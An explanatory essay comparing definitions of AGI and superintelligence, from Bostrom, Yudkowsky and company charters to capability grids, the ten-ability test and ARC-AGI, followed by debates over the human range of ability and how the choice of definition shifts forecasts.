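Despite its specific numbers, the definition cannot be tested directly, because nobody can assemble tens of thousands of experts and cut them off from everything invented since 2010. The closest substitute is the historical record. If a large field worked on a problem throughout the 2010s without solving it, and a machine then solved it within a year, that would be good evidence that the machine met the standard for that problem. The evidence would be imperfect, because the researchers acquired new tools during the decade and were rarely well coordinated, and because the machine could build on what they had learned. It would also cover only one problem, while the definition requires success at virtually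 all of them.

A machine that met this standard might still be unable to cure ageing or restore the climate. Genewein and colleagues stress that experiments on living things take time and that there are problems no computer can solve. Superintelligence is defined by comparison with people, so a machine can be far better than people at working on a problem and still fail to solve it.

### How companies use the word

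Zuckerberg defines superintelligence as "AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way". Taken literally, this is stricter than Bostrom's definition because it allows no exceptions, but looser because any margin is enough. No machine could meet the literal definition, since people can already play noughts and crosses perfectly. It is also unclear whether "human" means a typical person or the best one. Showing that a machine falls short is easy, because a single task at which people still do better is enough.

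Meta wants to build what it calls "personal superintelligence", meaning AI that helps individuals pursue their own goals. Outlook India lists possible uses including discovering medicines, personalising education and helping people develop software. A very good AI tutor and assistant could do much of this without surpassing humans in every way, so Meta could sell the product long before it met Zuckerberg's definition.

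Microsoft has adopted the term "humanist superintelligence" for advanced AI that serves people and stays under their control. The term describes whom the system should serve and how much autonomy it should have, but not how capable it must be. Under every definition in the table, a machine that escaped human control could still be superintelligent.

OpenAI has used "superintelligence" for systems dramatically more capable than even AGI, so the term can be no clearer than the company's definition of AGI. Safe Superintelligence, a company founded in 2024, calls a safe superintelligence its one goal and one product, but it doesn't specify a level of performance that would let an outsider tell whether it had succeeded.

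*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes companies' definitions of AGI as political instruments that direct attention to certain capabilities and help set the conditions under which investors or regulators might demand proof. The looser language about superintelligence gives companies even more freedom. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "superintelligence is arriving", citing advances in coding, scientific research and complex problem-solving. If he meant AI that surpasses humans in every way, people can test the claim by looking for tasks at which it doesn't, but if he meant personal superintelligence, the launch of a sufficiently useful assistant might be enough to prove him right.

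### A machine as good as the best specialist

A machine that equaled the best living specialist in every field would diagnose cancer as well as the best oncologist, cross-examine witnesses as well as the best barrister and prove theorems as well as the best mathematician. No human has ever had such a range. The machine would outperform any one person in every field except possibly that person's own.

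The machine easily meets Bostrom's 2014 definition if "humans" means typical people. It fails his 1998 definition if the comparison is field by field, because it only ties with the best brain in each field. It fails Yudkowsky's definition more clearly, because he requires a significant lead over everyone. This machine would not even be weakly superhuman, since it doesn't beat the best specialists most of the time.

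A single copy of the machine falls far short of Genewein and colleagues' main definition of superintelligence, because no specialist could do in one year what tens of thousands could do in ten. But they also say that a system that only reaches expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably already be a form of superintelligence, at an unnamed level between AGI and their main definition.

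Running more copies of the machine could make it qualify as a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of instances working in parallel. If the machine's owner ran 50,000 copies at ten times human speed, they would do in one year what 50,000 specialists do in ten years, and with better tools than people had in 2010. They might still lose to the human group if they coordinated badly or all had the same blind spots. If they won reliably, though, the same software would be a superintelligence in a large data centre but not on one computer. The extra copies would help much less under Yudkowsky's definition, because 50,000 copies that each match the best barrister might still cross-examine a witness no better than that barrister does.

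## How is AGI defined?

Definitions of AGI differ in what they measure, while definitions of superintelligence differ mainly in how far a machine must surpass people.

### A name for an old ambition

John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where he and his colleagues hoped to give machines the full range of human intelligence. By about 2000, people were also using the term for chess programs and spam filters, and the original ambition had become slightly disreputable. Goertzel told Musser that in the 1990s people regarded anyone who talked about building real thinking machines as "a nutcase".

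According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a group of researchers began planning a book in 2001 and needed a title. They rejected "real AI", and "synthetic intelligence" satisfied nobody. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence" on the group's email list. The group settled on the name in 2002, and it spread with the book and a series of workshops that began in 2006.

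The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security. Participants in an online discussion of the term didn't know this until he told them around 2005. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in essentially any industrial or military operation. Later definitions tend to keep only one of these elements.

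At least two people who helped choose the name AGI thought the ability to learn made a system general. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (Bui, 2025) quotes Peter Voss, who asks for a system that can acquire an extremely wide range of knowledge and skills by itself. According to Fletcher and Khan, Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. Neither Voss nor Wang mentions jobs or compares the machine with a human.

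### Economic definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition doesn't require a system to be conscious or think like a human.

Fletcher and Khan compare this with two other companies' definitions. Google DeepMind describes AGI as AI that is "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", while Microsoft describes it as the point at which an AI can match human performance at all tasks. A machine that only matched human workers at everything would meet Google DeepMind's and Microsoft's definitions but not OpenAI's, which requires it to outperform humans. A machine that did 60% of valuable work superbly and the rest very badly would meet only OpenAI's definition.

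The charter doesn't specify how to count "most" work, which could mean most occupations, most hours or most pay, and it doesn't exclude physical work. The value of work can also change once machines do it. If a machine makes legal drafting nearly free, drafting may account for a smaller share of the economy than before, and the work that remains valuable will be whatever the machine can't do. Machines could then become more capable without getting closer to meeting the definition. Fixing the list of occupations at a particular date would prevent this, but Aguilera Briones finds no rule in the charter for interpreting that list as the economy changes.

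Holden Karnofsky introduced the term "transformative AI" in 2016 at Open Philanthropy, the grant-making organisation now called Coefficient Giving, to mean AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition depends on AI's effects rather than on a comparison with humans. A system that could only do scientific research might therefore be transformative without being general, while a system as capable as any human might not be transformative if it cost too much to run or governments kept it out of use. The definition suits people who mainly care about consequences, but it gives them little warning, since nobody can confirm such a transition until it is well under way.

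Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, offers a version that people could test earlier. In his "Economic Turing Test", which Fletcher and Khan describe, an AI agent does a job without revealing that it is an AI, and it passes if the employer decides to hire it. Mann considers AI transformative when it can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by pay. This answers one of the questions that the charter leaves open. But the test measures whether AI can replace workers, and how much the economy changes also depends on how many employers use it to do so. The test also works only for jobs that a candidate can do unseen.

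### Levels of performance

Morris and colleagues replaced the single threshold with a grid. One axis is performance, with five levels above "no AI", and the other is generality, which is either narrow or general. The table gives their examples from 2023.

| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
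| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue at chess | None |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold at predicting the shapes of proteins | None |

On the grid, the chatbots of 2023 were more general than Deep Blue but three levels below it on performance, which explains how people could call them both a breakthrough and a disappointment. The grid also puts AGI and superintelligence on one scale, because Morris and colleagues call a general system at the top level superintelligence.

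Percentiles are easy to understand, but they measure rank, not ability. A small improvement could take a machine from the 50th percentile to the 90th in a field where most professionals are about equally good, while the same rise might take years in a field with a few outstanding people.

"Levels of AGI" rates autonomy separately from ability, and an AI can serve as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert or an independent agent. A more capable system can be given more autonomy, but it doesn't have to be. A hospital could use a system of expert ability only as a consultant, which would carry different risks from letting it treat patients alone. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous", so the hospital's decision to limit the system's role could cast doubt on whether it was AGI under that definition.

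The framework does not include a test. Morris and colleagues describe what a good set of tasks would contain, including "metacognitive" tasks such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but they leave others to build the set. Fletcher and Khan object that this leaves open which tasks should count.

### Ten abilities and their average

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of tasks from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists built the theory over a century by giving people many tests and looking for groups of tests on which the same people tended to do well. They interpreted each group as a broad ability made up of narrower ones. The table gives scores out of ten for the abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues adapted for machines.

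| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising words to composing essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating information during a task | 2 | 4 |
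| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new experiences | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling facts fluently without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quick reading, writing, reactions and comparisons | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

A total score of 100 means AGI. The tests describe tasks and include examples, and anyone can give them to a system and grade the answers by hand. This makes it harder for a company to raise its score by training on published questions, although two graders may disagree.

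Hendrycks and colleagues test abilities separately because a system's strength in one area can mask a weakness in another, which they call a "capability contortion". A model that can't form lasting memories may reread a huge record of earlier work each time it starts, and one that misremembers facts may look them up. The researchers argue that rereading takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that require weeks of accumulated context. A supporter of an economic definition could reply that people also keep notes and use libraries, and that employers care only whether the work gets done. Under that definition, a successful workaround counts in full, even though the ten-ability test would still show the ability as missing.

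It is also uncertain whether tests designed for people measure the same thing in machines. Aguilera Briones points out that the long record of testing humans can't establish this. The theory is based on patterns in human scores, and people who do well in one ability tend to do well in the others. A profile with full marks for mathematics and none for memory storage doesn't fit that pattern, so a list of abilities based on machines' results might divide intelligence differently.

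Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that weighting the ten abilities equally is also a choice. Language models do best at knowledge, literacy and mathematics, which make up three of the ten. Counting these three as a single ability would lower GPT-5's score from 57 to 47 and GPT-4's from 27 to 19. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) starts from the same psychological theory but gives half the weight to the senses and movement. Under that scheme, a system with no body and perfect marks for everything else would score 50%.

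An average can also hide a near-total failure. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90 with no ability to store memories, and that this "amnesia" would severely limit it. For this reason they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, tries to build the penalty into the score with a family of averages:

AGI(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

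Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores as percentages, and p determines how much a high score can make up for a low one. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores' product, so a single zero makes the result zero. When p is −1, low scores count even more heavily.

Fourati used slightly earlier figures, which gave GPT-5 an ordinary average of 58. The geometric mean was 16 for GPT-5 and 0 for GPT-4. Fourati's preferred measure, which averages the results for every p from −1 to 1, was 24 for GPT-5 and 7 for GPT-4.

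The 16 is somewhat doubtful because one of GPT-5's scores was zero, which should make its geometric mean zero too. The result is higher only because Fourati replaced zeros with a tiny positive number. Replacing them with one point out of 100 would give about 39. The geometric mean is also extremely sensitive to changes in very low scores. Fourati imagines a successor that matches GPT-5 except that it scores 30% for memory storage. Its ordinary average would be three points higher, but its geometric mean would rise from 16 to about 55. Fourati notes that 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's results on a hard reasoning benchmark, where two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. But that is a different test with its own scale, so the resemblance may be a coincidence.

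A system with full marks for every ability scores 100 on all these averages, whatever the value of p, and no other system does. The choice of average therefore affects how far away AGI appears to be and how fast machines appear to be approaching it, but not which machine would qualify.

No model later than GPT-5 seems to have a published score on the test. The project website of Hendrycks and colleagues lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In September 2026, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues) still took its machine scores from the same table. The figure of 57 therefore measures a model from 2025 and is weak evidence of how its successors would score.

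### Learning efficiency

Chollet objects to measuring skill at all. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that developers can buy skill at almost any task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so a high score may show only how much they spent. Without its weights for different tasks and training histories, his formula for the efficiency of learning is roughly this:

intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

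Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond what the system has already met. Priors are the relevant knowledge it starts with, and experience is the relevant information it receives while learning. If two programs learn to play a new card game equally well, one after ten games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent, unless its designers had built in a winning strategy. Chollet expresses these quantities in terms of the lengths of computer programs, so nobody can calculate them exactly, which is also true of the Legg-Hutter score.

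His practical substitute is ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks run by the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. They consist of puzzles that ordinary people can solve without special knowledge but that a system can't solve from memory. In the latest version, ARC-AGI-3, a system enters an unfamiliar game-like environment without instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Its score depends partly on how many actions it needs compared with people.

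Under the foundation's working criterion, AGI will have arrived when people can no longer come up with tasks that are easy for humans but hard for AI. One such task is enough to rule a system out, but solving any finite set of puzzles doesn't prove that it qualifies, because somebody may still think of such a task.

This is why the foundation could celebrate a nearly perfect score without declaring AGI. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reports that the best models scored below 1% when ARC-AGI-3 came out, and that Chollet said rapid improvement would be a sign of real progress. Within months, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the foundation called this a meaningful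 step change but denied that it proved AGI, because closed, predictable puzzles don't capture the complexity of the real world.

Critics may suspect the foundation of unfairly changing the criteria for success. The foundation publishes each new version openly, but Aguilera Briones notes that scores on different versions aren't comparable, which makes long-term progress hard to follow.

The benchmark also captures only part of Chollet's definition. It counts the actions a system takes inside the puzzle, but not the enormous amount of text it learned from beforehand. The 2019 formula would count whatever part of that text helped with the task. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, makes the same complaint about language models in general. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and have read far less, yet learn and reason much better.

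### "Powerful AI"

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, avoids the term AGI because he finds it imprecise and burdened with science fiction. In an essay of October 2024 on how AI could benefit the world, he wrote instead about "powerful AI" and described the system he had in mind:

- it is more intelligent than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics and writing;
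- it can use a computer in every way that a person working remotely can;
- it can carry out tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary;
- it has no body but can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer;
- its owners can run millions of copies, which work separately or together;
- each copy works at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

Amodei summed this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Much of the description concerns how many copies run and how fast, which none of the AGI definitions above specify. The description is also far more demanding than the usual idea of AGI. Millions of fast copies that cooperated well might even meet Genewein and colleagues' definition of superintelligence, which requires a system to outperform tens of thousands of experts.

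A description like this is easier to picture than a threshold, and people can check its features one at a time. But Amodei doesn't say whether a system with only some of the features would count. If a system had every feature except the ability to stay on task for weeks, readers would have to decide for themselves whether it was powerful AI.

### Do the definitions describe one thing?

Aguilera Briones argues that "AGI" doesn't refer to a single thing, because the leading definitions measure different things and further testing of a system can't settle which to measure. The philosopher W. B. Gallie called terms like "art" essentially contested, because they praise as well as describe and competent users never stop disagreeing about them. Aguilera Briones thinks "intelligence" resembles these terms in several respects, but doesn't claim that it matches them completely.

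The second part of the argument is that the vagueness is useful. A company can change its definition to make AGI seem near when it wants to raise money and far off when it wants to avoid regulation, without contradicting itself. Public announcements are vague. In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, both suggested that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observes that neither statement specified a definition, a test or a threshold. This doesn't show that they were vague on purpose, and Aguilera Briones declines to infer a motive just because somebody benefits.

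Aguilera Briones proposes a procedure for examining definitions in place of yet another definition. An assessor rates each one as low, partial or high on five questions:

1. Could competent people test a system and agree on the result?
2. Does the definition require breadth, with the range of tasks fixed in advance?
3. Does it take a clear position on autonomy?
4. Does it specify what the system is compared with?
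5. Does the rule keep the same meaning over time?

The assessor doesn't add up the ratings, because a total would hide the disagreements. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system has met the definition, who can check or appeal the verdict, and who can change the rule. The definitions by Hendrycks and colleagues and by Chollet rate best, with high ratings for testability, breadth and comparison. OpenAI's charter gets a partial rating on every criterion.

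Aguilera Briones then applies the procedure to the claim that the systems of 2023–2025 were AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult at many tasks. This claim combines a demanding standard from one definition with a lenient test from another. It can succeed if its supporters choose the tasks, but it fails if "well-educated adult" is used in Hendrycks and colleagues' sense, since such an adult can also form memories.

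Aguilera Briones, the only person to have used the procedure so far, selected the definitions, devised the questions and assigned the ratings, and acknowledges that nobody has checked whether independent assessors would agree. Anyone using the procedure, such as a regulator, would know more about what each definition assumes but would still have to choose one.

A common reply is that the science is young. Researchers have often worked productively with loose terms until their instruments improved. In the eighteenth century, mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed between their fixed points, and nobody had a theory to show which was right. People still measured temperature, and physicists settled on an absolute scale only in the nineteenth century. If the definitions of AGI are imperfect measures of one underlying quantity, better tests should likewise bring them into agreement.

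There is some evidence that a single quantity underlies the different abilities of AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two studies from 2024 which found that the abilities of various systems correlate closely with the computing power used in their initial training. The ten-ability scores give weaker support. The total more than doubled between GPT-4 and GPT-5, but memory storage, memory retrieval and speed didn't improve at all.

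Even if people agreed on what quantity to measure, they would still have to decide how much of it counts as AGI. Researchers can often avoid that decision by reporting a system's scores and leaving the label to others. Aguilera Briones accepts that a loose term may be good enough for coordinating research, and that people who want early warning of danger may reasonably prefer a definition that sometimes counts a system as AGI too soon. But a contract or regulation that depends on whether AGI exists requires a yes-or-no answer, and the people it affects may not be able to wait for better measurements.

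## Is there a single human level for AI to reach?

Most definitions of AGI compare a machine with people, as if human ability were a single point on a line that AI crosses once, from below. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, call this the linear model. They find it in Bostrom's 2014 book, which describes a machine that roughly matches a human baseline, later equals the combined intellect of humanity, and eventually far exceeds it. If this model is right, AI will reach the human level on a particular date, and the main uncertainty is how long it will stay there.

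### How wide is the human range?

Yudkowsky thinks an AI would spend hardly any time at the human level. He argues that the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein, which people see as wide, is tiny compared with the one between a mouse and a chimpanzee. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) illustrates this with invented dates. An AI that reached the level of a mouse in 2020 and a chimpanzee in 2030 might match an ordinary person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

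*Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) describes the argument that AI should cross the human range "in a blink" because the slowest and the sharpest humans have almost identical brains, so that range must be very narrow within the space of possible minds. Grace calls this argument only superficially plausible. Her research project, AI Impacts, has since looked up how long machines took to cross the human range in particular tasks.

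| Task | Starting level | Final level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human rating, 2006 | About 49 |
| Draughts | Respectable amateur, 1952 | Beat the second-highest-rated player ever, 1994 | About 40 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Best in the world, 2017 | More than 30 |
| Classifying photographs | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 |
| The quiz show *Jeopardy!* | Weaker champions | Above the best champion, 2011 | 2 or 3 |

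The draughts and quiz figures are from AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, and the photograph figure is from AI Impacts (2020). The quiz figure covers only the top of the human range, and AI Impacts guesses that crossing the whole range took at least a decade.

Chess has the best records because players have Elo ratings, which measure strength by results against other rated players. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), a 1957 program was rated about 800, typical of a beginner. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, when the best human rating was 2851. AI Impacts could not find the sources for the chart that gives the 1957 figure, but later ratings also show a slow climb. The rating list in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* begins in 1984 with a machine at 1631, slightly better than an average player, and machines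 took more than twenty years after that to pass the champions.

Chess programs also improved at a similar pace before and after they reached the human level. On these figures, they gained about 43 points a year up to 2006 and about 47 a year from then until 2020.

Go provides evidence for both sides, because programs took decades to surpass amateurs but only months to go from beating their first professional to beating one of the greatest. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the crossing to 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player after more than thirty years of progress in the field. But Slate Star Codex recounts that no program had beaten a professional in an even game as late as September 2015, and that by March 2016 AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, four games to one.

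Human brains are very alike, yet AI has usually taken a long time to cross the range of human ability. AI Impacts suggests that much of the variation between people may come from harmful mutations, which enter the population in every generation before natural selection removes them. Breaking a random part can make a machine much worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. A brain-dead person's brain can also have much the same structure as a healthy one, but this doesn't show that the step between them is easy to engineer. Similar brains are therefore poor evidence that AI developers will find the human range narrow.

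The case histories are good evidence against any rule that machines cross the human range quickly. They are weaker evidence about the future, because most concern board games and the programs were built for a single task. More general systems have sometimes moved faster. On the ten-ability test of Hendrycks and colleagues, OpenAI's models improved from four out of ten in mathematics to full marks between 2023 and 2025. AI Impacts also allows that a machine able to improve itself might cross the range much more quickly than the single-task programs did.

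Slate Star Codex considers another explanation, that a machine can seem to stay near human level when it is much better than people at some parts of a task and much worse at others. Self-driving cars in 2017 had better reflexes than any driver but handled ice and stray animals badly. But it would be a strange coincidence if such mixtures kept averaging out to roughly human performance. A commenter on the post replied that people only hold contests between humans and machines where both have a chance, so nobody holds one for spreadsheet calculations.

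### Five abilities that improve at different speeds

Uneven progress makes it hard to say when a machine has reached the human level, even if everyone accepts the measurements. In the following invented case, a person scores 100 in each of five abilities. A machine starts at 50 in all of them and improves by a fixed amount each year.

| Ability | Gain per year | Year 2 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
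| Mathematics | 50 | 150 | 300 | 550 |
| Writing | 30 | 110 | 200 | 350 |
| Programming | 25 | 100 | 175 | 300 |
| Planning | 10 | 70 | 100 | 150 |
| Learning from experience | 5 | 60 | 75 | 100 |
| Average | 24 | 98 | 170 | 290 |

The machine matches or beats a person in most of the five abilities from year 2, and its average score passes 100 a month later. But at least one ability stays below the human level until year 10, and by then the machine scores at least three times as high as a person in three of the five, so it is never equal to a person in all five at once.

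Giving more weight to the weak abilities makes little difference. If learning from experience counts for half the total, the average still passes 100 just before year 3, because the gains in mathematics offset the low score. But if no ability can earn more than 100, as in the ten-ability test, the average reaches 95 in year 5 and then rises by only one point a year. Anyone following that average would think progress had nearly stopped, although the machine's uncapped score in mathematics almost doubles over the same five years.

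The numbers are more precise than any real measurement could be. Nobody knows what it would mean to write 3.5 times as well as a person, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that any formula for combining abilities into one score has about equally plausible alternatives that give very different results. But the main point doesn't depend on units, because researchers can find that a machine beats people at mathematics and loses to them at planning just by comparing the two on each kind of task.

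Genewein and colleagues expect real systems to follow this pattern. They write that AGI will be superhuman on many tasks from the start, because current models are already superhuman in many respects. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, warns that people who wait for a machine to act just like them before they expect superintelligence may be caught off guard. Today's chatbots would have to lose some of their skills to resemble a normal person.

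An uneven profile also limits what one result can show. People fall for optical illusions, but this doesn't prove that they lack general intelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a bizarre mistake doesn't prove that a machine lacks it either, and that a high IQ score doesn't establish broad ability in a machine, even if it tends to accompany other abilities in humans. They also predict that people will probably keep some advantages for as long as human brains differ in design from AI. This prediction is less secure, because a different design makes an uneven profile likely but doesn't guarantee that any particular weakness will last.

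### A yardstick that moves

The invented case also keeps the human score at 100 for ten years, but real people improve as their tools and education improve. If a definition requires a machine to outperform humans but doesn't date the human level, the threshold rises over time.

How fast the human level rises depends on which tools the humans may use. Chess players study with computers but compete without them, and the best human rating rose only from 2851 in 2006 to 2882 in 2014. The best program gained more than 650 points between 2006 and 2020, so the rise in human ratings hardly mattered. But if the humans may consult the program during the game, they can do at least as well as it does by copying its moves, so no program can surpass them. Genewein and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting the humans to the technology of 2010.

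The work that economic definitions of AGI count as valuable also changes over time. In *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that people switch to tasks that machines don't yet do.

Observers also change their minds about which tasks show intelligence. Mastery of chess seemed to be a pinnacle of human intellect until a machine achieved it. John McCarthy reputedly complained that as soon as something works, no one calls it AI any more. Comparing AI with humans as of a fixed date does not prevent this, because the list of impressive tasks can change even when human ability has not improved.

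### LeCun against Hassabis

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, rejects the idea that human-level intelligence is general. In December 2025, when he was about to leave Meta, he said on a podcast that there is "no such thing as general intelligence", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. He thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and seems general only to humans. He gave the example of chess, saying people "suck" at it because their memory is too small to search through many possible continuations.

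Demis Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He wrote that human brains come close to this and are approximate Turing machines, a reference to Alan Turing's idealised computer, which can carry out any computation. He also found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

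*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, by LeCun and three co-authors, argues that even if the brain is approximately a Turing machine, people have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems and don't notice their blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, often considered the best chess player in history, is good only compared with other people, since it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays much better.

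Both arguments prove too much. An ordinary laptop with unlimited memory could also carry out any computation, so this property can't be what makes a mind intelligent. Hassabis applied the same description to AI foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. A month later at Davos, according to Fortune (2026), he said current AI systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, so he must require something more. But if handling only a tiny fraction of all possible problems makes a mind specialised, every finite mind is specialised, including any machine people could build.

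Much of the two men's quarrel is about the word "general", since they agree about much of what people can do. Neither denies that people play chess badly compared with computers, or that people can learn a very wide range of skills. The two men also agreed at Davos that large language models alone would not lead to human-level intelligence.

LeCun and his co-authors want researchers to stop trying to match the human mix of abilities. They propose aiming instead for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do and can also take on useful tasks that people can't. Researchers would then measure progress by how quickly a system learns new tasks. This avoids treating the human mix of abilities as the standard, but somebody has to decide which tasks are important, and the definition still compares AI with humans.

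### Would crossing the threshold matter?

Narayanan and Kapoor think people would learn little from AI reaching even an agreed threshold. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, which clearly worked once it exploded and had immediate effects. They expect AGI to have no such clear proof or immediate effects, so a company's announcement that it has built AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to act differently.

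Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a technology changes an economy only as people adopt it. Companies have to develop products, retrain staff and reorganise their work, and governments have to settle the rules. Electricity, computing and the internet took decades to spread. Adoption also determines what a system can do. Whether an AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether people let it run large experiments on patients, so laboratory tests of the AI cannot settle the question. They conclude that if AGI means AI with transformative effects, people can recognise it only in retrospect.

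This is a good argument against expecting the whole economy to change soon after an announcement. It works less well for an ability that AI companies would be the first to use. They could use an automated AI researcher at once, without waiting for hospitals or law firms to reorganise. Genewein and colleagues think AI improving AI would arguably have the largest effects if machines could do all of the research.

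Steady improvement in AI could suddenly speed up research, because the work people still do is a bottleneck. If their share of the work falls from 10% to 1%, the limit on the speed of research rises from ten times the old pace to a hundred times. If it falls to zero, people no longer limit the speed.

In AI Snake Oil, Narayanan and Kapoor list the cost of computing, the need for real-world data, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas as limits on AI progress. But they admit they could be wrong about self-improvement, that it might bring some abrupt effects, and that early warning systems for it are important. They object that definitions of AGI don't track self-improvement, since AGI could arrive long before or long after it.

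The five-ability case shows how that could happen. If AI research needs only mathematics, writing, programming and planning, the machine can do it at the human level from year 5, three years after it matches people in most abilities and five years before it matches them in all. If research also requires learning from experience, the machine cannot do it at that level until year 10.

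## How much does a forecast move when only the definition changes?

A forecaster with one fixed belief about AI progress can honestly give dates for AGI that are twenty years apart, because definitions require machines to do different shares of human work. In this invented example, the forecaster expects the share of tasks that AI can do, p, to follow a logistic curve, which climbs slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches 100%. The curve passes 50% in 2030 and has a scale of three years, which determines how gradual the climb is. AI then reaches any given share at

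date = 2030 + 3 · ln(p / (1 − p))

where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Share of tasks that the definition requires | Date |
|---|---|
| Half | 2030 |
| 90% | About 2037 |
| 99% | About 2044 |
| 99.9% | About 2051 |

Each step down the table multiplies the ratio of tasks AI can do to tasks it can't by roughly ten, which takes about seven years on this curve. The forecaster's view of the technology is the same in every row. The definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires "most" economically valuable work, belongs near the top of the table, while one that requires "virtually all" tasks could belong in any of the lower rows.

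A definition that requires every task has no date, because the formula gives infinity when p is 1. A reader might take "every" to mean all but one. If human work consists of 1,000 tasks, all but one is 99.9%, which gives a date of 2051. Dividing the same work into a million smaller tasks raises the threshold to 99.9999% and moves the date to 2071.

The effect also depends on how gradual the rise is. With a scale of six months, the four dates in the table would fall within three and a half years, and the choice of definition would hardly matter. With a scale of six years, they would span 41 years. Real progress may not follow a logistic curve. AI that speeds up its own development could finish the difficult tasks sooner, and some physical work could take much longer to automate.

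### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and journals four times, and its surveys show how far real forecasts move with the wording. Some respondents answered a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and others a question about full automation of labour (FAOL). Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give the definitions:

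- HLMI arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".
- FAOL arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable", and an occupation qualifies once machines without human help could do it better than people and at lower cost.

Both questions included instructions to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "Think feasibility, not adoption". A machine that somebody could build would therefore count even if no employer wanted it.

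| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

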